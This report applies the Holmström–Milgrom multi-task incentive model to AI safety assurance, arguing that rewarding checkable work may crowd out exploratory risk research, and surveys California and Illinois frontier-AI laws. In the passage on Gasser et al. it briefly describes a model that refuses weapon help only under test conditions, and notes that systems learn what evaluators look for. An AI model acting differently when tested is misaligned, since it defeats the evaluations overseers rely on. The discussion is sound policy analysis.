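# What happens when only the checkable parts of AI safety work are rewarded

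## What is the multi-task problem, and how does it reach AI safety?

In the economics of contracts, the multi-task problem arises when a worker has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them. If the employer pays for the measurable duties, the worker has a reason to take time from the others. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the problem its standard form in 1991. It applies to artificial intelligence because governments, customers and auditors want companies to make their AI systems safe, but they can confirm only some of that work from documents and tests and have no good way to confirm the rest.

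*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) introduces the problem with a dispute over American schools. Some reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their students' test scores, expecting teachers to work harder and take more interest in how their students did. Opponents replied that teachers would focus on the tested skills and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, and how students speak and write. They preferred a fixed salary. Holmström and Milgrom report the opponents' argument as one side of a live controversy and offer no data on schools. They add a model in which the opponents can be right even if the tests are accurate and the teachers conscientious.

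Economists describe such a situation as one between a principal, who wants work done and sets the reward, and an agent, who does the work and knows more about it. Here the school district is the principal and the teacher is the agent. The teacher chooses how much effort to make, though Holmström, in his Nobel lecture *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), warned against taking "effort" literally. In a job with several duties, it mostly means time and attention, and how the agent divides them. The district cannot see effort. It sees measured performance, here a test score, which depends on the teacher's work on the tested skills and on luck, such as how many students had flu on the day of the test.

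The simplest pay rule adds a bonus to a salary:

pay = b + a × (measured performance)

The fixed salary is b, and the strength of the reward, a, is how much the agent gains for each extra unit of measured performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a district pays a teacher $50,000 plus $400 for every point by which the class average beats last year's, and that an extra hour of drill each week adds two points. That weekly hour earns the teacher $800 a year, while the same hour spent on essays earns no bonus. Before the bonus, the teacher's pay was the same either way. Now choosing essays over drill costs the teacher $800 a year, even though the district never discouraged essays.

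When a principal rewards checkable work, hard-to-check work may disappear, a loss called displacement. This can happen only if the agent was already doing some of the unrewarded work. Holmström and Milgrom assume this about teachers, reasoning that people may enjoy a job up to some limit and need extra pay only to go beyond it. The tasks must also compete. Economists call two tasks substitutes when doing more of one makes the other harder, and complements when doing more of one makes the other easier. If drilling grammar makes essays easier to teach, a bonus for grammar scores may lead teachers to teach more essay writing.

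Safety work at AI companies divides in a similar way. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, usually publishes a safety framework, a policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from those models. Anthropic (2026), for example, describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. The checkable work includes the framework itself, the scores from a list of tests, the date on an incident report and the name of whoever signed a release decision, all of which an outsider can inspect.

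Other safety work, such as exploratory risk research, is harder to check. An engineer notices that a model behaves oddly in one run out of a thousand and has to decide whether to spend a month studying it. A research team looks for dangers that nobody has yet described and in most months finds none. An auditor who sees a month without findings cannot tell a careful search from an idle one, at least at reasonable cost. Assurance is the evidence a developer gives outsiders to show that it did its safety work well. Outsiders can act only on what they can confirm, so rewarding a developer for its assurance mainly rewards the checkable part of its work. The worry is that the engineer will then work on a report that outsiders can check instead of studying the odd result.

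### What counts as a reward

In the model, a reward is anything the agent gains from better measured performance, including avoiding a penalty, so regulation can reward developers even though no regulator pays them per test. Legal compliance is the clearest example. Under California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

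A clean audit can also bring a reward. California does not require AI developers to commission one, but under one of two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, an audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm, as the legal news site Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains. A good public rating improves a company's reputation, but raters can grade only what they can see. Karnofsky, who led the latest rewriting of Anthropic's policy and writes in a personal capacity, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the original idea relied on companies wanting to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had set for themselves. Customers can provide a commercial reward. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of American rules on frontier AI, advises businesses to review their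 contracts with developers for new safety and reporting duties, and a developer that can produce the reports is better placed to keep the contract. Inside the company, the reward may be a good performance review, so researchers will finish evaluations if their manager counts them.

These rewards differ in strength, and the Californian fine is weak. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million, and developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue face lighter transparency duties. For a company just above that line, one violation costs at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. If developers risked only fines, the theory would predict little displacement and little extra checkable work. A lawsuit after an accident or the loss of a large customer could cost far more, so liability and customers probably supply most of the pressure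 on developers.

One difference from schools is that teachers do not write the test, whereas California can fine a developer for breaking a framework that the developer wrote. A company that fears the fine can protect itself by promising only what it can easily show. In that case, the pull towards checkable work begins when the company drafts the framework, well before an audit.

### Between the public and the company, and inside the company

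The problem arises at two levels. Between the public and the developer, the principal is a regulator or a customer and the agent is the developer as a whole. Within the developer, the principal is the board or the management and the agent is a team or a single researcher. Managers are therefore agents to a regulator and principals to their own researchers.

Public pressure can affect how staff inside a company spend their time. Managers who expect a penalty for a late or thin report will assign somebody to write a good one, and the person best able to write it is often someone who would otherwise be studying the model. Karnofsky warns that safety-minded staff may do much of the work such policies create, leaving them less time for what should be their top priorities.

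The pressure may not reach a company's researchers, however. A teacher has a fixed number of hours, but a company can hire people to handle the paperwork without taking time from its researchers. This works less well the more the checkable tasks need the same scarce experts as the research. Checkable work can also displace research inside a company without any outside pressure. A head of research who promoted people by the number of evaluations they published would cause this even in a country with no AI law.

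On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House, summarised in National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. Each company is to run internal controls on its models, keep an internal team that checks those controls, bring in an external auditor and appoint an independent board committee to oversee both sets of reports. The external auditor helps the public check the company, and the internal team helps management check its staff. The accord carries no penalties, so for now a company that honours it gains mostly reputation. The auditor and the internal team are both to establish whether the controls operate as intended, but the accord gives nobody in particular the harder task of judging whether those controls address the right dangers.

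### What displacement is not

Displacement is easy to confuse with cheating. Holmström describes the Atlanta public schools, where investigators concluded that 44 of 56 schools had cheated on a 2009 test and found 178 teachers and principals guilty of correcting students' answers. He also describes Wells Fargo, where branch managers under tight sales targets opened accounts without customers' knowledge. Strong rewards for a measured result led to both cases, and Holmström treats the empty accounts as a second activity in a two-task model, one that raises the measure but produces almost nothing. Even the 1991 paper mixes displacement and cheating a little. To illustrate the distortions that testing can cause, Holmström and Milgrom cite a South Carolina teacher who cheated by giving her students test answers, though their main worry was about teachers who don't cheat but stop teaching essays.

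The difference matters in law because a prosecutor can prove a lie. A companion provision, section 22757.12 of California's *Business and Professions Code*, forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the provision exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that publishes every required document and writes nothing untrue, but moves its best people off open-ended research to meet the deadlines, has not violated this ban. A heavier fine for lying would make the developer more careful with its documents but would give it no reason to move those people back to research.

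Poor measurement of a single task is a separate problem. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that a model's behaviour under test may differ greatly from its behaviour in use, partly because developers and their systems learn what evaluators look for. For example, a model might refuse to help someone make a weapon only under test conditions. Its score would then be wrong about what the test is meant to measure, and a better test would correct it. Displacement can happen even when every score is correct, because the loss is in work that no score covers. A better test does not fix that and may make it worse, because a principal who trusts a measure will be inclined to attach a larger reward to it. Holmström makes the general point that a measure's accuracy is not enough reason for a principal to base pay on it.

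In AI assurance, displacement happens within safety work, so it differs from the familiar trade-off between safety and performance. A developer can spend more on safety every year, and be able to prove it, while the part that nobody can check shrinks. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies how minimum safety standards affect the companies that build and adapt an AI system, but it describes the system only by its performance and its safety, and treats safety as a single quantity. Holmström's remarks on the oil company BP also concern a trade-off between safety and performance. He thinks a push for successful exploration, which managers could measure, probably helped to cause the Gulf of Mexico spill by compromising safety, which was hard to monitor.

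### A tendency of unknown size

The theory predicts that if checkable and hard-to-check safety work compete for the same people's attention, a stronger reward for checkable work will draw attention away from the rest. Holmström explains that, in general, the size of this effect depends on how badly the principal measures the neglected task and how strongly the tasks compete. The model doesn't supply either quantity for an actual developer, so the loss might be anything from a few unimportant hours a month to the research that would have found the next serious danger.

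The evidence in the 1991 paper does not settle the size of the effect either, even for ordinary firms, because it concerns the contracts that companies choose. Holmström and Milgrom point out that fast-food franchisees pay royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and keep the rest, while managers of near-identical stores that the chain owns typically get no explicit bonus. That pattern fits a fear that managers paid on this month's sales would neglect the store's long-term value, but it does not show how much they would have neglected it.

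The loss of unrewarded work is harder to measure at an AI company because outsiders could not see that work well in the first place, so its absence leaves few records. In a school, a researcher can give students a second test that carries no bonus and compare the results. A second test of judgment about unfamiliar risks would be very hard to write, and if someone did write a cheap and reliable one, regulators could start rewarding that too. The remaining option is an expensive one-off study of how safety staff spend their time before and after a new audit or rule.

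## What does the Holmström–Milgrom model prove?

The 1991 model shows which quantities determine how much work a reward displaces, and it gives the best reward strength for any values of those quantities. For some values, the best reward for checkable work is zero, even when the principal can measure that work perfectly. A case with two tasks, where the principal can measure task 1 but not task 2, is enough to show why.

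### The parts of the model

The agent chooses how much effort to put into each of two tasks, t1 and t2. This effort has a private cost to the agent, C(t1, t2), which is the monetary value of whatever the agent gives up by working, such as an evening at home. It also produces a benefit for the principal, B(t1, t2), again in money. Holmström and Milgrom assume that the cost rises faster and faster as effort grows while the benefit rises more and more slowly, so there is always a point beyond which more effort isn't worth its cost.

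The principal sees only measured performance, written x, which serves as a signal of effort:

x = t1 + luck

Luck averages out to zero, and its variance, σ², measures how widely it scatters the results. The general version of the model allows many signals, each of which may respond to several tasks. The benefit itself need not be one of the signals, just as a school district never observes how curious its pupils will be at thirty.

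Pay follows the rule from the previous section, b + a·x. Because x depends partly on luck, so does pay, and the agent dislikes that risk. In the model, an uncertain wage is worth its average minus a risk charge of ½·r·a²·σ², where r measures how strongly the agent dislikes risk and σ is the typical effect of luck on x. If the teacher's bonus is $400 a point and luck typically moves the class average by three points (σ = 3), luck moves the teacher's pay by about $1,200 in a typical year. With r at 0.0001 per dollar, the teacher would give up $72 a year to avoid this risk. If the district doubles the bonus, the charge quadruples to $288.

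The two parties' payoffs, and their sum, are:

agent: b + a·t1 − C(t1, t2) − ½·r·a²·σ²

principal: B(t1, t2) − b − a·t1

joint surplus: B(t1, t2) − C(t1, t2) − ½·r·a²·σ²

The salary b and the average bonus a·t1 cancel out of the sum because they only move money between the two parties. The principal therefore does best by choosing the a that maximizes the joint surplus, then setting b just high enough for the agent to take the job.

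The principal cannot choose t1 and t2 directly, however. The agent adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it pays. Let C1 and C2 be the cost to the agent of one more unit on task 1 and on task 2. The agent stops where

C1 = a and C2 = 0.

Task 2 is unpaid, so the agent does it only as long as it is worth doing for its own sake. If work on task 1 makes task 2 more burdensome, raising a makes the agent stop task 2 sooner.

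### Why pay follows a straight line

A principal could use a pay rule other than b + a·x. Holmström recounts that the economist James Mirrlees showed a principal can get almost ideal effort by paying a fixed wage and imposing a severe punishment if the result falls below a very low cutoff. A diligent agent would almost never fall below the cutoff, so the punishment deters slacking and puts hardly any risk on anyone who works. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. It depends on an agent who chooses effort once, in advance, and then waits.

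Real agents see their results as they come in, and this can affect when they work. A salesperson who has already reached a monthly target, or can no longer reach it, will hold the next sale back until the new month begins. If her pay rises in a straight line with sales, the next sale earns her the same amount in either month, so she gains nothing by delaying it. In an earlier paper, from 1987, Holmström and Milgrom proved that a straight-line pay rule is the best of any shape when the agent can see the results so far and adjust effort continuously. The proof also assumes a form of risk aversion in which the agent's wealth doesn't affect how much the agent minds a gamble.

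This supports the model best for commissions and piece rates over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. Holmström and Milgrom acknowledge this, and say they will apply the model more widely because it is so easy to work with. A pass-or-fail audit of a company is more like the monthly target than straight-line pay, so the exact figures below do not apply to it, but rewarding one task can still draw effort away from others.

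### The best reward when only task 1 counts

Suppose the principal raises a slightly. The agent's response depends on three more quantities. C11 is how fast the cost of one more unit on task 1 rises as t1 grows, and C22 is the same for task 2. C12 is how much an extra unit on one task adds to the cost of the next unit on the other. It is positive when the tasks are substitutes and negative when they are complements.

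An extra unit of task 1 raises C2 by C12, and cutting task 2 by one unit lowers C2 by C22. The agent therefore cuts task 2 by C12/C22 units to bring C2 back to zero. This ratio, the rate of displacement, is the amount of hard-to-check work lost for each extra unit of checkable work.

The agent also has to raise C1 to the new a. An extra unit of task 1 raises C1 by C11, but the accompanying cut in task 2 makes task 1 easier, which lowers C1 by C12 × C12/C22. The net rise is C11 − C12²/C22. If this net rise is small, a slightly higher reward leads to much more effort on task 1.

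Now count what one extra unit of task 1 does to the joint surplus. It brings in B1, the principal's benefit from that unit, and costs the agent C1, which equals a. It also loses C12/C22 units of task 2, each worth B2 to the principal. The agent saves nothing by dropping them, since C2 was zero. Finally, the higher a needed to call forth the unit adds rσ²a(C11 − C12²/C22) to the risk charge. At the best reward the gains and losses balance:

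B1 − a − B2·C12/C22 = rσ²a(C11 − C12²/C22)

Solving for a gives the formula in the 1991 paper:

a = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / [1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22)]

The numerator is the value of one more unit of checkable work minus the value of the hard-to-check work it displaces. The denominator is a discount for risk, which grows with the noise in the measure and the agent's dislike of risk, and shrinks when the agent responds strongly to reward. When work on one task makes the other neither harder nor easier, C12 is zero and the formula reduces to B1/(1 + rσ²C11), the usual answer for a job with one task.

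The assumption that cost rises ever faster guarantees that C11 − C12²/C22 is positive, so the denominator is at least one. Noise can therefore shrink the best reward but cannot change its sign. The best reward is negative only when the numerator is, which happens when B2·C12/C22 exceeds B1. In that case, measuring task 1 more accurately makes the best reward more negative.

A negative reward would mean paying teachers less when their pupils score well. Few employers could enforce this, because a teacher could tell the class to leave answers blank. Holmström and Milgrom point out that when an agent can always freely lower the measured result, the best available reward is zero instead. It can therefore make sense for an employer not to reward a desirable activity, even one it can measure without error.

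The formula contains C12 but no matching term for how the tasks combine in the principal's benefit. The tasks therefore count as complements here only if writing the report makes the research easier for the person doing it. A good report may be worth more when good research lies behind it, but that does not make the two complements in this sense.

Economists usually test for the risk discount by checking whether incentive pay is weaker where the environment is more uncertain, and *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that empirical research has not borne this out. That is a problem for the denominator of the formula. Displacement appears in the numerator, which contains neither r nor σ², so a reader who distrusts the theory of risk can set r to zero and keep the rest.

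### Two tasks with numbers

A simple cost function shows the formula at work:

C = ½t1² + ½t2² + g·t1·t2 − v·(t1 + t2)

The squared terms make each task more tiring the more the agent does of it. The number g is C12, so a positive g makes the tasks substitutes and a negative g makes them complements. The number v is the satisfaction that the agent gets from each unit of work, paid or not. With this cost the agent's two conditions are

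t1 + g·t2 − v = a and t2 + g·t1 − v = 0.

Suppose the tasks are substitutes, with g = 0.5 and v = 6. Without a reward, the agent puts 4 units of effort into each task. With a reward of 3 for task 1, the agent puts 8 units into task 1 and 2 into task 2. Total effort rises from 8 to 10, so an observer who counted hours would conclude that the agent was working harder.

If the tasks are instead complements, with g = −0.5 and v = 2, the agent again starts with 4 units of effort in each. A reward of 3 now raises effort to 8 in the measured task and 6 in the unmeasured one. The measured task gains 4 units, as before, and the unmeasured task gains 2.

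Whether the principal comes out ahead depends on what the tasks are worth. Suppose each unit of task 1 is worth 1 and each unit of task 2 is worth 3, and ignore risk. The table also includes a case in which the tasks are independent, with g = 0 and v = 4.

| Relation between the tasks | Effort with no reward | Effort with a reward of 3 | Principal's benefit, before and after | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
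| Substitutes (g = 0.5) | 4 and 4 | 8 and 2 | 16, then 14 | −0.5 |
| Independent (g = 0) | 4 and 4 | 7 and 4 | 16, then 19 | 1 |
| Complements (g = −0.5) | 4 and 4 | 8 and 6 | 16, then 26 | 2.5 |

The three agents behave identically until the principal introduces the reward, so even a principal who had observed both tasks perfectly before then could not tell which agent would neglect task 2.

The last column follows from the formula. When the tasks are substitutes, each extra unit of task 1 displaces half a unit of task 2, which is worth 1.5, so the best reward is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. When they are complements, each extra unit of task 1 adds half a unit of task 2, so the best reward is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, which is more than task 1 is worth by itself. If task 2 were worth less than 2 a unit, the best reward would be positive even when the tasks are substitutes.

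When the tasks are substitutes, the joint surplus is 40 with no reward and 32 with a reward of 3. The best reward, −0.5, raises it only to about 40.2. If the principal could measure both tasks perfectly and pay 1 for one and 3 for the other, the surplus would be about 44.7. In this example, the right reward for checkable work prevents a loss of 8 but recovers almost none of the surplus lost because the principal can't check the other task.

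### When the principal can measure task 2 badly

Few tasks are wholly impossible to measure. An employer can ask customers whether they were happy, although, as Holmström notes, people with bad experiences complain more often than people with good ones report them, and some important customers have no time to answer. Suppose that the principal measures task 1 perfectly and has a noisy measure of task 2, with variance s². The general solution in the 1991 paper then gives two rewards:

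a2 = B2 / (1 + r·s²·C22)

a1 = B1 − r·s²·C12·a2

The first line is the usual discount for risk. The second lowers the reward for a task that involves no risk, because the other task is hard to measure. For the substitutes in the table, the rewards are as follows.

| Noise in the measure of task 2 (r·s²) | Best reward for task 1 | Best reward for task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
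| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| No measure at all | −0.5 | 0 |

The best reward for task 1 falls from the task's full value to below zero across the rows, even though the task's value, its cost to the agent and the accuracy of its measure stay the same.

Holmström explains the logic by starting from full pay for the measured task. The agent is then doing the right amount of that task, so lowering the reward slightly loses almost no value there. With the lower reward, the agent also gives up less pay by spending time on the other task, so the principal can get the same attention to quality with a smaller, less risky bonus. A principal can therefore encourage hard-to-check work either by paying for it on whatever poor measure exists or by paying less for whatever competes with it. When no measure exists, only the second option is available.

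### One pool of effort

Proposition 1, the paper's best-known result, concerns an extreme case in which the agent's cost depends only on the total attention spent, C(t1 + t2), and not on how it is divided between tasks. Holmström and Milgrom illustrate it with a builder who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice.

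The model makes two further assumptions. First, the job is worth nothing to the owner if the builder gives the unmeasured task no attention, however punctual the builder is. Second, the builder is content to work up to some amount t̄ without extra pay, because the cost of working is lowest there. Formally, C′(t̄) = 0, where C′ is the cost of one more hour. It follows that the best straight-line contract pays a fixed wage, with a = 0, even if the builder does not mind risk.

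The proof compares three kinds of contract. The paper swaps the task numbers at this point, but this report keeps task 1 as the measured task.

1. With a = 0, neither task pays anything extra. The builder works t̄ hours and does not care how they divide, so the owner can ask for the best split. The job has some positive value, B*, and the builder bears no risk. The joint surplus is B* − C(t̄).

2. With a above zero, an hour on the measured task earns something and an hour on the other earns nothing, while both cost the builder the same. The builder puts every hour into the measured task, and the job is worth nothing. The joint surplus is zero, less the cost of the hours and any risk charge. The cost cannot be lower than C(t̄), so the surplus is at most −C(t̄), which falls short of the fixed wage by at least B*.

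3. With a below zero, the builder avoids the measured task altogether and works at most t̄ hours on the other. The owner could have asked for that same split under a fixed wage, without the risk charge, so a negative reward cannot do better.

The proof that a fixed wage is best holds even if the agent does not mind risk. Having to compensate the agent for risk only makes the alternatives worse. This is striking because, in a job with one task, the best contract for an agent who does not mind risk offers the strongest possible reward, letting the agent keep the full value of each extra unit produced.

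Suppose the builder is happy to work ten hours, and the job is worth √(t1·t2) thousand dollars, where t1 and t2 are the hours spent on the two tasks. If the owner pays a fixed wage and asks for five hours on each task, the job is worth $5,000. If the owner then adds a reward of one cent for punctuality, the builder spends all ten hours on punctuality, and the job is worth nothing.

No real builder would do that for a cent. The collapse is sudden because the model treats hours as perfectly interchangeable. Holmström and Milgrom list this among their caveats, since it makes every activity an equal substitute for every other and excludes complements. The formula for a with separate values of C11, C22 and C12 covers the cases in between, where displacement grows gradually with the reward. Proposition 1 is more useful as evidence that zero can be the right reward than as a forecast of how fast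 work will disappear. It also assumes that the agent doesn't care how the hours are divided and so does as the principal asks, which requires the principal to know what to ask for.

The proposition could explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus or penalty for finishing on time, although delays are common and can badly disrupt a household. Commercial construction contracts often include one. Holmström and Milgrom argue that commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and check quality, and rewarding speed does less harm. They concede in a footnote that homeowners' frequent design changes are another plausible reason, since each change would cancel the deadline.

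The best contract also depends on who owns the result that nobody can measure. In Proposition 2, the unmeasured task is looking after an asset, such as a machine or a firm's good name. If the principal owns the asset, a fixed wage is best, as before. If the agent owns it, neglect costs the agent money, and the best contract strongly rewards current output to keep the agent from putting too much effort into the asset and too little into production. The agent then bears the risk of changes in the asset's value, so this arrangement suits agents who tolerate risk and assets whose value is fairly stable. A principal can also avoid much of the conflict by giving the two kinds of task to different people.

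### The work that nobody pays for

All of these results assume that the agent would do some of the unmeasured work without a reward. Models with one task usually assume that an unpaid agent does nothing. Holmström and Milgrom explain in their ninth footnote that this simplification is harmless in those models because the amount of unpaid work does not affect the best contract. When there are several tasks, the amount of unpaid work can determine which contract is best.

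In the example with substitutes, the best reward depends heavily on v, the satisfaction the agent gets from work. Suppose v is zero, while g stays at 0.5 and the values at 1 and 3. Without a reward, the agent does nothing on either task. With a reward of a, the agent does a units of task 1 and none of task 2. Because the reward displaces no hard-to-check work, the best reward, ignoring risk, rises from −0.5 to 1, the full value of the measured task. A principal should pay such an agent for checkable work, since the agent would otherwise do nothing.

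A little voluntary work is enough to reverse this. A reward of 1 beats no reward only while v is below about 0.3. At that level, an unrewarded agent spends 0.2 units on task 2, a twentieth of what the agent in the table spends. The exact threshold depends on the invented values, especially the assumption that the unmeasured work is three times as valuable as the measured work. But the model only requires that the agent do some valuable work voluntarily.

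When the tasks are complements, rewarding the checkable one also increases work on the hard-to-check one. With g = −0.5 and v = 0, the agent again does nothing without a reward, but a reward of 3 leads it to do 4 units of task 1 (checkable) and 2 units of task 2 (hard to check).

In Proposition 1, the agent works t̄ hours even without a reward for performance. If t̄ were zero, the agent would do no work for a fixed wage. With a positive reward, the agent would do only the measured task, which is worthless alone, so no contract could make the job worthwhile. The advice to pay a fixed wage therefore assumes that the agent is already motivated to do the essential part of the job.

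At the other extreme, the agent wants exactly what the principal wants, which the model represents as B = −C. Holmström and Milgrom note that setting a = 0 then gives the ideal result, since the agent will choose the right efforts unprompted, and rewarding any one task can only pull the agent away from those efforts. Most agents lie somewhere between this one and the agent with v = 0, and we can't tell from the algebra where a frontier developer falls in that range.

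### When the measure itself points the wrong way

The agent in the table neglects task 2 because it competes with task 1. A reward can also go wrong when the tasks do not compete, if the measure counts something the principal does not want. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that contracts that pay on a measure other than the principal's objective generally fall short of the ideal, even when the agent does not mind risk, and that the best contract depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Prendergast (1999) traces the name "multi-tasking" to both Baker's paper and Holmström and Milgrom's.

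Holmström gives a two-activity version. The principal values only the first activity, so B = t1, but the measure adds up both, x = t1 + t2. For example, an AI company might reward staff for each completed evaluation, where t1 is effort on evaluations that could reveal a danger and t2 is effort on evaluations that only add to the count. Suppose the two activities are independent, with cost ½t1² + ½t2², and luck plays no part.

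The agent puts *a* units into each activity because the measure treats them alike. With full pay (*a* = 1), the agent does one unit of each. The useful unit brings the principal 1, but the two units together cost the agent 1, so the joint surplus is zero. With *a* = 0.5, the benefit is 0.5 and the cost is 0.25, which leaves a surplus of 0.25, the highest that any reward on this measure can achieve. If the measure counted only the useful activity, full pay would give a surplus of 0.5.

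The remedy is again a weaker reward, but for a different reason. The empty evaluations take no effort away from the useful ones here, because C12 is zero, and useful effort rises with a. The principal limits a because raising it also increases the effort wasted on empty evaluations, which the principal pays for through the salary needed to keep the agent in the job.

In Baker's model, the agent knows something that the principal does not, such as whether another evaluation this week would teach anybody anything, and the measure gives the same credit either way. Holmström and Milgrom show in a footnote that this is a version of their own problem, because effort in a useful week and effort in a useless week are two tasks that the principal cannot tell apart. The agent then works too little when work matters most and too much when it matters least. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*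 (Baker, 2002) uses a multi-task model to describe any performance measure by two numbers, its risk and its distortion. An exact count of completed evaluations has almost no risk but can still be highly distorted.

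## Which parts of AI safety work can an outsider check?

Applying the model to a frontier developer requires deciding which of its safety tasks an outsider can measure. Usually an outsider can measure only part of a task, because it is easier to confirm that a piece of work exists than that someone did it well. For example, a signed release memo shows that someone signed it, but learning whether the signer had read the test results and could have refused takes much more investigation.

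### Eight kinds of safety work

Published documents are the easiest to confirm, since anyone can see whether a safety framework is online and when it last changed. Judging its content takes longer, because a framework can have a heading for every topic the law names and still commit the company to almost nothing.

An outsider who can query a model can rerun a completed test and compare the scores. The rerun doesn't show why the company chose that test over others, and the tested version may differ from the one customers use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, calls one form of this mismatch configuration drift. After the test, a company may give the model a new tool or loosen a filter, and the same underlying model can then do things the test never covered. The proposal also warns that auditors easily end up examining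 "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant", often without meaning to.

Security controls are unusual because an outsider can test their quality directly by paying people to try to break in. The testers still have to attack the right targets. Brundage and colleagues describe how a company might guard its public product well while leaving its training servers or the files that hold the model comparatively exposed.

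Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to judge. To find out whether a model could help build a weapon, testers have to draw the ability out, which is called elicitation. They may give the model tools, better prompts or more computing time, or train it further on the subject. If the model succeeds, it has the ability, but if it fails, the testers may not have tried hard enough. An outsider can read the list of methods and count the hours, but can find out whether the effort was sufficient only by trying harder, and a second failure leaves some of the same doubt.

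A threat model is an account of who might cause harm with an AI system and by what steps. An expert reviewer can find mistakes in one, but omissions are harder to find because the reviewer has to think of the missing danger first. When a company decides to release a model, an outsider can use the meeting minutes and checklist to confirm that it followed its own procedure. The outcome doesn't reliably show whether the company was careful in judging the remaining risk acceptable, because luck also affects it. Exploratory risk research mainly leaves records of inputs such as salaries and computing power, and occasionally a paper.

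| Safety work | Evidence an outsider could get | How a company could do it in form only |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | The text, its date, earlier versions | Cover every required topic in terms too vague to break |
| Completed tests | Scores, methods, a rerun | Choose tests the model is sure to pass, or test a version unlike the one on sale |
| Sign-offs | Name, date, rank of the signer | Get a signature from someone who hasn't read the file or can't refuse |
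| Security controls | Settings, logs, attempted break-ins | Harden the systems that auditors visit and neglect the others |
| Effort to draw out a dangerous ability | List of methods, hours, computing power, an independent attempt | Try each listed method once, briefly, and report that the model failed |
| Quality of the threat model | The document, opinions of other experts | Describe familiar dangers at length and leave out the awkward ones |
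| Decision to release | Checklist, minutes, interviews with those present | Fill in the checklist after management has fixed the date |
| Exploratory risk research | Budgets, hours, computing power, papers | Relabel routine tests as exploration, or study questions with safe answers |

Most entries in the last column require no false statement and take much less work than the real thing. For a rerun test or an attempted break-in, an outsider with money can tell real work from work that only looks real. For a threat model or a year of exploratory research, the best available evidence is usually another expert's opinion, and the next expert may disagree.

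### What California and Illinois require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the enacted text, requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including its thresholds for recognising dangerous abilities, its security practices and its use of outside assessors. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these approaches. For example, the framework must cover how the developer reviews whether its safety measures are adequate when it decides to release a model. A developer that wrote that one manager looks them over the day before would have described its approach.

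The reporting duties are also mostly about whether a report exists. With each new model, a developer must publish a report that gives the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering the incident.

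A company's duty to follow its own framework and the ban on misleading statements come closer to addressing the quality of its safety work, but they only hold the company to what it chose to write. The legislature seems to have accepted this limit. It declares in the opening findings that it intends to create more transparency, and that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

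The statutory definition of catastrophic risk narrows the law's scope further. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage from a model that helps make weapons, carries out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Dangers that nobody can yet foresee fall outside this definition, and none of the ten topics concerns exploratory risk research.

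*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. Published on 10 November 2026, about a year after the law passed, the report treats important choices as still open, including how detailed the frameworks should be. If officials insist on detail, each framework will contain more promises that they can enforce. The report also concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, so the state's means of verifying companies' claims are less developed than its reliance on companies to design their own practices.

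Illinois reused most of the text of California's law and added a requirement for independent audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the duty to publish a framework starts a year later, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Annual audits of large developers also begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, as another law firm notes in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

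The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor's report to state whether the developer "substantially complied" with the bill's section on frameworks and disclosures, describe any material deviations, explain the audit's method and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. These terms come from the version that the Senate sent to the House, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no House amendment to it.

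Most of these questions are about whether something exists, since the developer mainly has to comply with a framework it wrote itself. The part that concerns quality is a "detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment" of the senior people responsible for them. An auditor who takes "empowerment" seriously could ask whether the person who signed a release had the power to stop it. The same section of the Act bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so on a plain reading the auditor should also consider whether the developer's public account of its risk management was fair. No auditor has yet had to apply the text.

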